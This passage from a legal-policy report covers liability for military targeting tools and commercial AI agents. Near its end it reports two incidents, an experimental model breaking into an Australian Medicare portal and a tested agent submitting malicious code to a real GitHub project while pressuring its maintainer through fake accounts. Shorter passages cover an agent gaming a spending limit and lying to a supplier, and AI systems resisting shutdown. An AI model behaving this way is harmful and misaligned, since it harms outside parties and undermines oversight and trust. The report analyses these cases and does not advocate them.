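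### Tools that only recommend

Governments disagree about whether Article 36 covers a tool that recommends targets but cannot fire. The ICRC and several legal scholars think states should review such tools. They argue that the words "means or method of warfare" would be redundant in Article 36 if they covered only explosive weapons. They also stress that, in practice, an officer with 40 seconds to check a target may do little more than approve the recommendation.

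Others take the narrower view that these tools are not weapons. A 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms used for attack. On this view, the missile does the damage and has had its own review, while the ranking tool resembles a map or an intelligence officer's briefing. If every decision aid needed a review, lawyers would have to examine satellites, radios and spreadsheets.

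The ranking tool should not be left out of review, although the worry about spreadsheets is reasonable. A map shows where a vehicle is and leaves the officer to judge whether it is military, a judgement the law requires of anyone who plans an attack. The ranking tool produces at least a preliminary answer to that question. It would be sensible to review tools that classify people or objects as targets and leave out those that only store or display information. A government that rejects this distinction still has a separate duty under Article 57 of the protocol to do everything feasible to verify its targets, which it can hardly do without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

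### Directive 3000.09

American policy has more detailed rules, although they concern approval inside the Pentagon and give victims no rights. They are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It classifies weapons by what a human still does:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.
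- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but a human can step in and stop it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a human operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous system may find possible targets, show them to the operator and rank them. The ranking tool is therefore at most semi-autonomous, as long as an officer really chooses the target. If the contractor changed the tool so that a drone attacked the first target on the list unless somebody objected within 30 seconds, the system would become autonomous, because the officer could only cancel an attack on a target the software had already selected.

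Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. Before it reaches the troops, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

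The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval in an urgent military situation, but cannot waive the legal review. Congress added a requirement that it be notified of waivers, as summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory work and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still lacks a clear definition.

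#### The ordered rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. Contractors should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 categories.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' ability to use their own judgement. The concern is that a less-tested weapon will hit friendly troops and civilians.

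*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the new version of the directive further into software. It argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone, although the decision to strike increasingly happens in the program that directs many drones. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without a human. That would exclude the ranking tool, because an officer makes the final choice. But CSIS adds that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the tool and probably much of the software in a modern headquarters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the present structure and tightening its terms, partly because people confuse the categories.

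A draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the existing review process into law. According to Liang, it would also require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and create a database of failures and near misses. Those records would help anyone who later had to establish why a tool recommended a school as a target. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

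### The November 2026 conference

The CCW experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but does not settle whether it should be binding. The ICRC considered these elements a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

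The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts were instead given a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

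Even a binding protocol might not cover the ranking tool. The experts' 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. A tool that waits for an officer's decision falls outside that description.

### From the state to the commander

The experts' draft places responsibility on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. Under Article 91 of the protocol, it may have to pay compensation if they break the law of war, and it cannot avoid this by blaming the contractor or the software.

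In practice, the victim's position is much weaker. Families usually cannot bring a claim under the protocol themselves, so they depend on their own government to raise the matter. A mistaken strike is also not always a breach, because the law requires feasible precautions, not perfect results.

A 1988 case illustrates both points. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew mistook the plane for a descending, attacking fighter, although the ship's Aegis computer system correctly showed it climbing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. The case is also a reason not to assume that a human decision will correct a machine's errors, since the crew erred despite having correct data.

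A commander can face criminal charges for deliberately attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for this crime, but carelessness is not enough. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A ranking tool is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate committed one. For example, it could apply if an officer approved targets without caring whether they were civilian and the commander ignored reports of this.

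According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 also makes commanders personally accountable for censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. It does not make a commander criminally liable for a tool's unintended mistake about a bus.

Article 36 gives the contractor and the developer no duties, and the International Criminal Court cannot try companies. It could try an employee as an accomplice, but usually only one who meant to help with the crime. Victims are therefore more likely to sue a supplier for money.

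### The government contractor defence

The ordinary component rules could make a supplier liable for a defective part, but military suppliers in the United States have an additional defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

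1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The idea is that the government should be free to balance safety against military needs. If suppliers had to pay for the government's choices, they would pass on the cost or refuse the work.

A general model made for civilians fits these conditions badly because the government did not choose its architecture, training data or behaviour. The Court explained that when an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. A developer that sells its standard model to the army is in much the same position as the maker of those helicopters.

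The second condition is hard to apply because nobody can specify a neural network's behaviour in detail. The government might instead require the ranking tool to identify 95 per cent of military vehicles correctly. If the tool meets this target, any particular mistake could fall within the permitted 5 per cent and so conform to the specification. But such a target leaves almost every design decision to the supplier, so a court might find it too vague to satisfy the first condition.

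The duty to warn is easier to meet, since developers already publish long reports on their models' weaknesses. But a developer that sells through a contractor needs to make sure its warnings reach the government. Internal tests that showed the model confusing buses with troop carriers would be damaging evidence if the developer had not disclosed them.

The contractor has a better claim to the defence than the developer, because the contractor may have built the target categories, confidence thresholds and display to detailed government plans. The defence would then cover a defect in those features, but probably not one that came with the general model.

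Suppliers may have broader protection for harm in combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because American law imposes no duty of care towards people the military targets in combat, even by mistake. Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors. If a court applied *Koohi* to the ranking tool, the developer would not be liable to the bus passengers, even if it met none of the *Boyle* conditions.

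### How far a supplier can keep control

A developer may prefer to prevent a use by contract rather than defend itself afterwards. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how well this works. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense (which also calls itself the Department of War) to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

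On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The order affected far more than the disputed contract, because a contractor could have lost its military work for using Claude at all.

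Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts that a judge in California blocked both orders and one of the designations on 26 March, and that a federal agency restored access a week later. The judge later ruled for Anthropic without a trial, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

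The other case concerns a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains the procedure. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case at the hearing in May, where its lawyer argued that a department that dislikes a model can simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The company's victory in California does not cancel this designation, so a defence contractor that wants to use Claude has to check the status of both cases.

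Anthropic's lawyer made a strong point about proportion, but in doing so also conceded how little a supplier's conditions can achieve. The department may choose a vendor that attaches no conditions. Even the California ruling, which protects a company from unlawful punishment, does not oblige the government to accept the company's terms.

NSPM-11 has since strengthened the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* says the restriction also covers material modifications. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum.

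The ban on unapproved changes makes military sense, because no army wants a supplier to switch off a tool in the middle of a battle, and a stable version is easier to review. But the clause could also stop a developer from withdrawing a model it has just found to be dangerous, unless officials agree.

The ranking tool's developer may have a contract only with the contractor. A clause against fully autonomous weapons would permit the tool as long as an officer chooses the targets. If the army later connected the list directly to its drones, the clause would forbid that use, but the developer might never find out because the model's weights would be on a classified network.

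### Arms-export lists

A model can also become a military item for export purposes when a contractor adapts it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, has a munitions list that includes equipment for acquiring and recognising targets that is specially designed for military use. The list also covers software specially designed or modified for such equipment. The EU's military list largely follows the Wassenaar list, and the United States has its own.

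The developer's general weights are unlikely to meet a test based on military design. The contractor's ranking tool probably meets it, and the weights might too after the contractor has fine-tuned them on images of tanks. If they do, the contractor would need an arms-export licence to send the fine-tuned weights to an ally, even though the developer could usually send the original weights there without one.

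### A strike on a bus

Suppose the tool puts a civilian bus at the top of its list, an officer approves the strike and 20 passengers die. The likely legal result depends on why the tool ranked the bus first.

| Cause | State | Commander | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army used the tool in a city after a review that covered only open country | Probably responsible for poor precautions | At risk after knowingly ignoring the danger | Probably not liable |
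| The contractor hid tests in which the tool confused buses with troop carriers | Responsible if it should have discovered this | Probably not liable | The contractor loses the *Boyle* defence |
| The developer changed a hosted model and nobody reviewed it again | Probably responsible for using an unreviewed version | Depends on what the commander knew | The developer fits *Boyle* badly |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error | Perhaps not responsible | Not liable | Perhaps not liable |

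A court that followed *Koohi* could dismiss the claims against the suppliers in every row.

The last row is the most troubling for capable agents. A review can consider only behaviour that someone anticipates, and a commander who did not expect the error did not intend it. If the army also took every feasible precaution, the strike may have broken no rule. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments in such cases, but the families have no right to them.

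A review may also never happen. The developer has no duty to submit its general model, because a model that can write letters and software is not a weapon when it is released. An army might buy it for office work and skip the review for the same reason. An officer might later paste in surveillance reports and ask which building to hit first. Article 36 covers the "adoption" of a new method of warfare, so the state should arguably review this practice once it becomes regular, but there is no new purchase or delivery to alert its lawyers.

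Many experts treat software as a weapon if its users intend it to injure people or damage objects, but disagree about software that only deletes data or stops a computer from working. A cyber agent ordered to "get into this network and find the supply plans" looks like a tool for espionage. If it shuts down a hospital's power to cover its tracks, it has had the effect of a weapon, although nobody designed or reviewed it as one. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such an agent, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. A careful government would review the agent for everything its tools and access allow it to do, whatever its orders are.

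## When the AI itself is treated as an actor

Under the laws discussed so far, a person, a company or a state answers for the harm that an AI causes. Some scholars and lawmakers want the law to treat the AI itself as an actor. They can mean quite different things by this:

- The AI is a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
- The AI's acts count as the acts of whoever uses it. Lawyers call this attribution.
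- A court judges the AI's conduct by a standard of care, much as it would judge a person's, but a human or a company pays.

A court can accept attribution or a standard of care without accepting personhood, although people often conflate these claims. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attribution achieves the practical results that supporters of personhood want. The law firm Jones Walker quotes the paper as saying that attribution "can operate without status".

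### Legal personhood

The best-known proposal for AI personhood came from the European Parliament. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* reported that the legal affairs committee easily passed a draft by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg who considered the existing rules insufficient. The full Parliament adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in February 2017. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The request wasn't binding, and the Commission never proposed a law creating electronic persons.

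In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of personhood suited them. They said a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and one modelled on companies would require people to run the robot. Of these objections, only the one about ability has become less convincing since then.

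Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), finds that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An autonomous agent may have no such person. In 2020 the European Parliament changed its position and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. As of November 2026, no AI system anywhere had legal personhood, according to Blycha and colleagues.

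Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and features of the landscape. The judge in *Garcia* remarked that a chatbot is not a person, even without such a law.

These statutes change little about who pays for harm, because courts can still attribute an AI's acts to its user. People could also get around them. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that an algorithm could operate through an ordinary legal entity. For example, someone could set up a company whose internal rules oblige it to do whatever an AI decides. The company would be a legal person even in Idaho, and a victim could sue it, but it might have no assets to pay damages.

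### Acts that count as the user's

American contract law dealt with the attribution of automated actions long before current AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means that can start an action or respond without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version as evidence that this has been settled for decades.

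An electronic agent can form a contract, but the law does not always settle whom that contract binds. The drafters' official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The comment also discusses future programs that could learn from experience and act autonomously, and it leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them. The federal statute on electronic signatures is stricter, upholding such a contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

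*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI cannot be a legal agent at common law and that programs are instruments of the people who use them. Treating a program as an instrument can leave its user worse off than the employer of a human assistant. If an assistant with permission to buy groceries orders a piano, the employer may escape the contract by showing that the seller had no reason to think the assistant had authority to buy one. The seller can then claim from the assistant. A person whose software orders a piano has a weaker argument, because the question of authority doesn't arise for a tool and the seller has no assistant to sue.

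In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied similar reasoning to a company's own chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. It argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and described the argument as "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

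The claim succeeded because the tribunal both attributed the chatbot's statements to Air Canada and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, one of the few kinds of negligence claim that regularly cover lost money, because the victim relied on what the defendant told them. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but no company has found a convincing answer to its reasoning.

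### Terms that leave the losses with the customer

A business that deals with other people's AI agents can use its terms of service to settle who is responsible for what those agents do. Under the 18 March 2026 version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement*, if a customer lets a third-party AI agent use their login details, the bank will treat the agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and need not check whether the agent had authority. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

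The definition of an agent is broad enough to cover software that takes "non-autonomous action" on someone's behalf, so even an old-fashioned budgeting program may count.

The agreement limits the bank's liability only as far as the law permits, and its terms cannot override consumer law. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act caps what a consumer loses through unauthorised transfers, and banks cannot contract out of it. But the cap does not cover transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, even if that person exceeded the consumer's instructions, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A court would probably give the consumer no more protection when an AI agent made the transfer. The customer's duty under the agreement to keep proof of having withdrawn consent is therefore important.

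JPMorgan has since started blocking outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, a step its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to have gone beyond customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. By late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

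The bank has a reasonable argument, because it did not choose the agent, cannot see the customer's instructions to it and cannot tell a mistaken payment from an eccentric one. But its terms apply only between the bank and the customer, so they do not stop the customer from trying to sue the company that supplied the agent.

### A standard of care for something without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what the defendant knew or wanted. Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape such rules by replacing its employees with software. They propose two remedies, both already familiar in law. A court can presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies who design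 or use the program are liable, not the program itself.

They defend this by asking why the law ever protects people who cause harm without meaning to. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits would discourage people from speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

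This argument is persuasive about programs but less so about the people who use them. A small publisher that uses AI to draft articles has its own right to speak, and a rule that makes it liable for carelessness, when a rival with human writers is liable only for recklessness, could discourage it from publishing. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts do not excuse someone who defames a public figure with the required state of mind just because listeners wanted to hear the statement. This shows that listeners' rights do not raise the standard for liability, but it does not address the publisher's right to speak.

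The outcome also depends on whether the court judges the agent's conduct or the integrator's. Suppose the home-care integrator tested its agent thoroughly and set sensible limits, but the agent still did something that no careful human carer would do. If the court compares the agent with a human carer, the integrator is liable, as an employer is when a normally reliable employee is careless, but if it compares the integrator with other designers, the integrator has done nothing wrong. Ayres and Balkin draw on both comparisons. For libel by a language model, they would judge the designer's conduct, because a model doesn't research a story as a journalist does and more closely resembles a defectively designed product. For an agent that does a carer's job, the comparison with a human carer seems fairer to the victim, who had no say in whether software or a person provided the care.

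### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on the AI itself. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. A legal person also has rights, but they argue that an entity can have rights without duties or duties without rights. Young children and people in comas have rights but few or no duties, and an AI agent could have duties but no rights. They acknowledge that slavery is the troubling precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model.

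O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on the ability of capable agents to read laws and reason about whether an action would break them. If a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. A human employee has no duty to obey an illegal order, and O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents that refuse such orders too. They consider this most urgent in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits and an obedient agent would remove the check that a reluctant employee provides.

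An agent that breaks its duties has no money to pay damages and may not care about punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law can rely mainly on design rather than punishment. Because an agent is an artefact, a government can require the people who build and use it to make it law-abiding from the start, much as a speed bump slows cars without a police officer. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a system trained by deep learning is not conventional code, and that its behaviour doesn't reduce to fixed rules. A requirement to make agents law-abiding can still work, but regulators would have to enforce it by testing how often an agent breaks the law, because nobody can guarantee that it never will.

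An agent might also obey a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, a risk that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses. If the home-care agent were told never to spend more than €500 without approval, it could place 30 orders of €500 each.

Critics also fear that developers would avoid liability by blaming the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the agent's duties would add to the developer's. They argue that calling the agent an actor more accurately describes what the developer has created, and that the developer should have to ensure that the agent acts lawfully. This answer holds as long as the statute makes the developer's duty explicit. A law that created duties only for the agent would leave victims with a defendant that has no money and give the developer an excuse.

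### Private-law rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Their aim is human safety, not AI welfare. They consider systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch such systems off, and the systems would have reason to prevent it. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

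A promise not to harm the AI would not help much because neither side could rely on it, but trade might help. If an AI can sell its work and keep the proceeds, and courts enforce its small bargains with people, both sides gain a little from each one and would lose all future gains by fighting. Salib and Goldstein compare this with economic ties between countries that distrust each other.

Owning property would also give the AI something to lose and give courts something to seize, which partly answers the objections about assets and deterrence. But an AI that can copy itself might move its money to a copy before judgment, and one that expects its developer to replace it next month has little reason to protect its savings. The argument from trade is also weaker if AI systems come to need little that people can offer. Even a far more productive party can gain from trade by specialising, but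 it might gain more by taking what the other side has.

The risk to victims is greater than under O'Keefe's proposal, because an AI with its own property looks like a separate defendant. Suppose the home-care agent were a legal person with €50,000 in its account, and its status shielded the developer and the integrator as a company's status shields shareholders. Its victims would recover less than 5 per cent of the €1,037,000 they have lost. Compulsory insurance could make up the difference, but a government can require the integrator to buy insurance without making the agent a person. A legislature could also grant private-law rights without such a shield, and it would be wise to keep the makers fully liable for harm to others.

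### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026. In the home-care case, the three verbs describe the developer, the integrator and the care company, respectively.

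A claimant still has to prove everything else, which in an ordinary negligence case means that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer can therefore still blame the integrator's instructions. According to the California Legislature, amendments of September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version.

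The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may not change the outcome of many cases, since California law already made people responsible for carelessness in managing their property, and *Moffatt* suggests that courts were unlikely to accept the excuse anyway. The prohibition does save claimants the cost of arguing against that excuse.

A developer barred from arguing that the agent acted alone may claim instead that the agent's actions were unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the route to the harm was new, complex or obscure. As with the EU defence for undiscoverable defects, much depends on how broadly the court describes what went wrong. For example, anyone could predict that an agent with an ordering account and no spending limit might overspend, even if they could not predict exactly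 how.

### The €15,000 of unwanted purchases

The patient in the home-care case has several possible ways to get the €15,000 back, and should try the cheapest first.

The patient may be able to return the goods. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as custom-made goods and hygiene products with a broken seal. If €11,000 of the purchases are returnable and the patient notices in time, only €4,000 remains in dispute. American law has no general equivalent for online orders.

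The seller can usually hold the patient to the agent's orders for the remaining goods, because the patient let the agent use the ordering account. One rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it doesn't cover errors made by their own agent. The patient has a better argument if the seller knew something was wrong, for instance because one flat had ordered 40 wheelchairs.

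The meaning of "knew" is harder to pin down if the seller's side is automated too. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer had known when writing the program, and upheld the trades. Looking at the programmer's knowledge worked because the program followed fixed rules, but it would work badly if two language models haggled over a price.

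If the patient's bank has terms like JPMorgan's, a claim against the bank will probably fail, so the patient's best remaining option is to sue the company that sold the home-care service. The patient has a contract with that company and can argue that a competent service would have had a spending limit or asked before placing large orders. Contract claims cover lost money. The outcome depends largely on whether the small print excludes such losses and, if it does, whether consumer law strikes out the exclusion as unfair.

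A patient whose contract is with the care company may also want to sue the integrator or the developer for negligence. Under AB 316, neither could argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. But the patient's loss is purely economic, and California courts rarely compensate such losses in negligence unless the parties have a special relationship. The integrator might have one with the patient because it designed the agent for this patient's needs, but the developer almost certainly doesn't.

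### Wrongs that require intent

Suppose the home-care agent tries to get a discount by falsely telling the supplier that it is buying for a hospital. A human buyer who did this would commit fraud, which requires knowing that the statement is false and intending the other side to rely on it. Here, the patient, the care company, the integrator and the developer knew nothing about the agent's statement. If one of them had told the agent to lie, that party would be liable, because using a tool to deceive someone is still fraud. Without such an instruction, it is possible that nobody committed fraud.

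An employer usually has to pay when an employee commits fraud at work, but that liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who runs a company with AI agents instead of staff and supervises none of them. The agents are not legal persons, which makes it difficult to hold the founder liable for what they do. If an agent made a false statement to a supplier to get a sale, the supplier could probably still cancel it, because contract law often allows this even when the false statement was innocent, but the supplier would lose the extra remedies for fraud.

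Intent can also affect how much a defendant owes. In American copyright cases, courts can normally award up to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company whose AI agent copied a thousand photographs without anyone's knowledge could argue for the $30,000 limit.

Lawmakers could fill much of this gap in claims for compensation. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues list evidence that a court might use, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and research into its inner workings, though they caution that the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision. They also suggest separate offences for AI agents, which would not require proof of a mental state. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would avoid the question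 of the AI's mental state. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties if the same conduct by an adult of sound mind would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime.

Criminal punishment is harder to justify on the basis of an intention that no human had. A court can order a company to repay a supplier on that basis, but imprisoning a manager would be unjust. Prosecutors can still charge people who used an AI agent to commit a crime, and in some cases those who recklessly ignored the danger. If everyone involved was merely careless, no human has committed a crime that requires intent.

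## Applying the labels to two incidents with AI agents

In the summer of 2026, two real AI agents acted against outsiders in ways no human had requested. One broke into an Australian government website while its developer was training and testing it. The other tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a British government test. Neither case involved an injury or a paying customer, the two facts that make the home-care patient's claim fairly easy.

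### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model should have used published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It ran commands there, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

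Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not learn of the break-in for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI contradicted this in a later statement. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

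OpenAI used the model only internally, had not put it on the market and did not intend to release it. It ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products. The company was therefore the developer, integrator and deployer, so there is no dispute about which business in the chain should be held responsible. The victim was a public agency that had not asked the agent to do anything.

Australian law governs the break-in because the computers are in Australia, and the country's criminal code covers computer offences whose results occur there, even if the accused acted abroad. American authorities might also act against OpenAI, a Californian company. Services Australia could try to sue for negligence, but its losses are mainly staff time and repairs, which are probably pure economic loss, and Australian courts compensate that only in limited circumstances. Australia's strict liability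 for unsafe goods covers software, but only if the manufacturer supplied it in the course of trade, and OpenAI never supplied this model to anyone.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government also plans an AI safety law for 2027.

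### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the 122 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test.

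Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. In October, AISI (2026) confirmed that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

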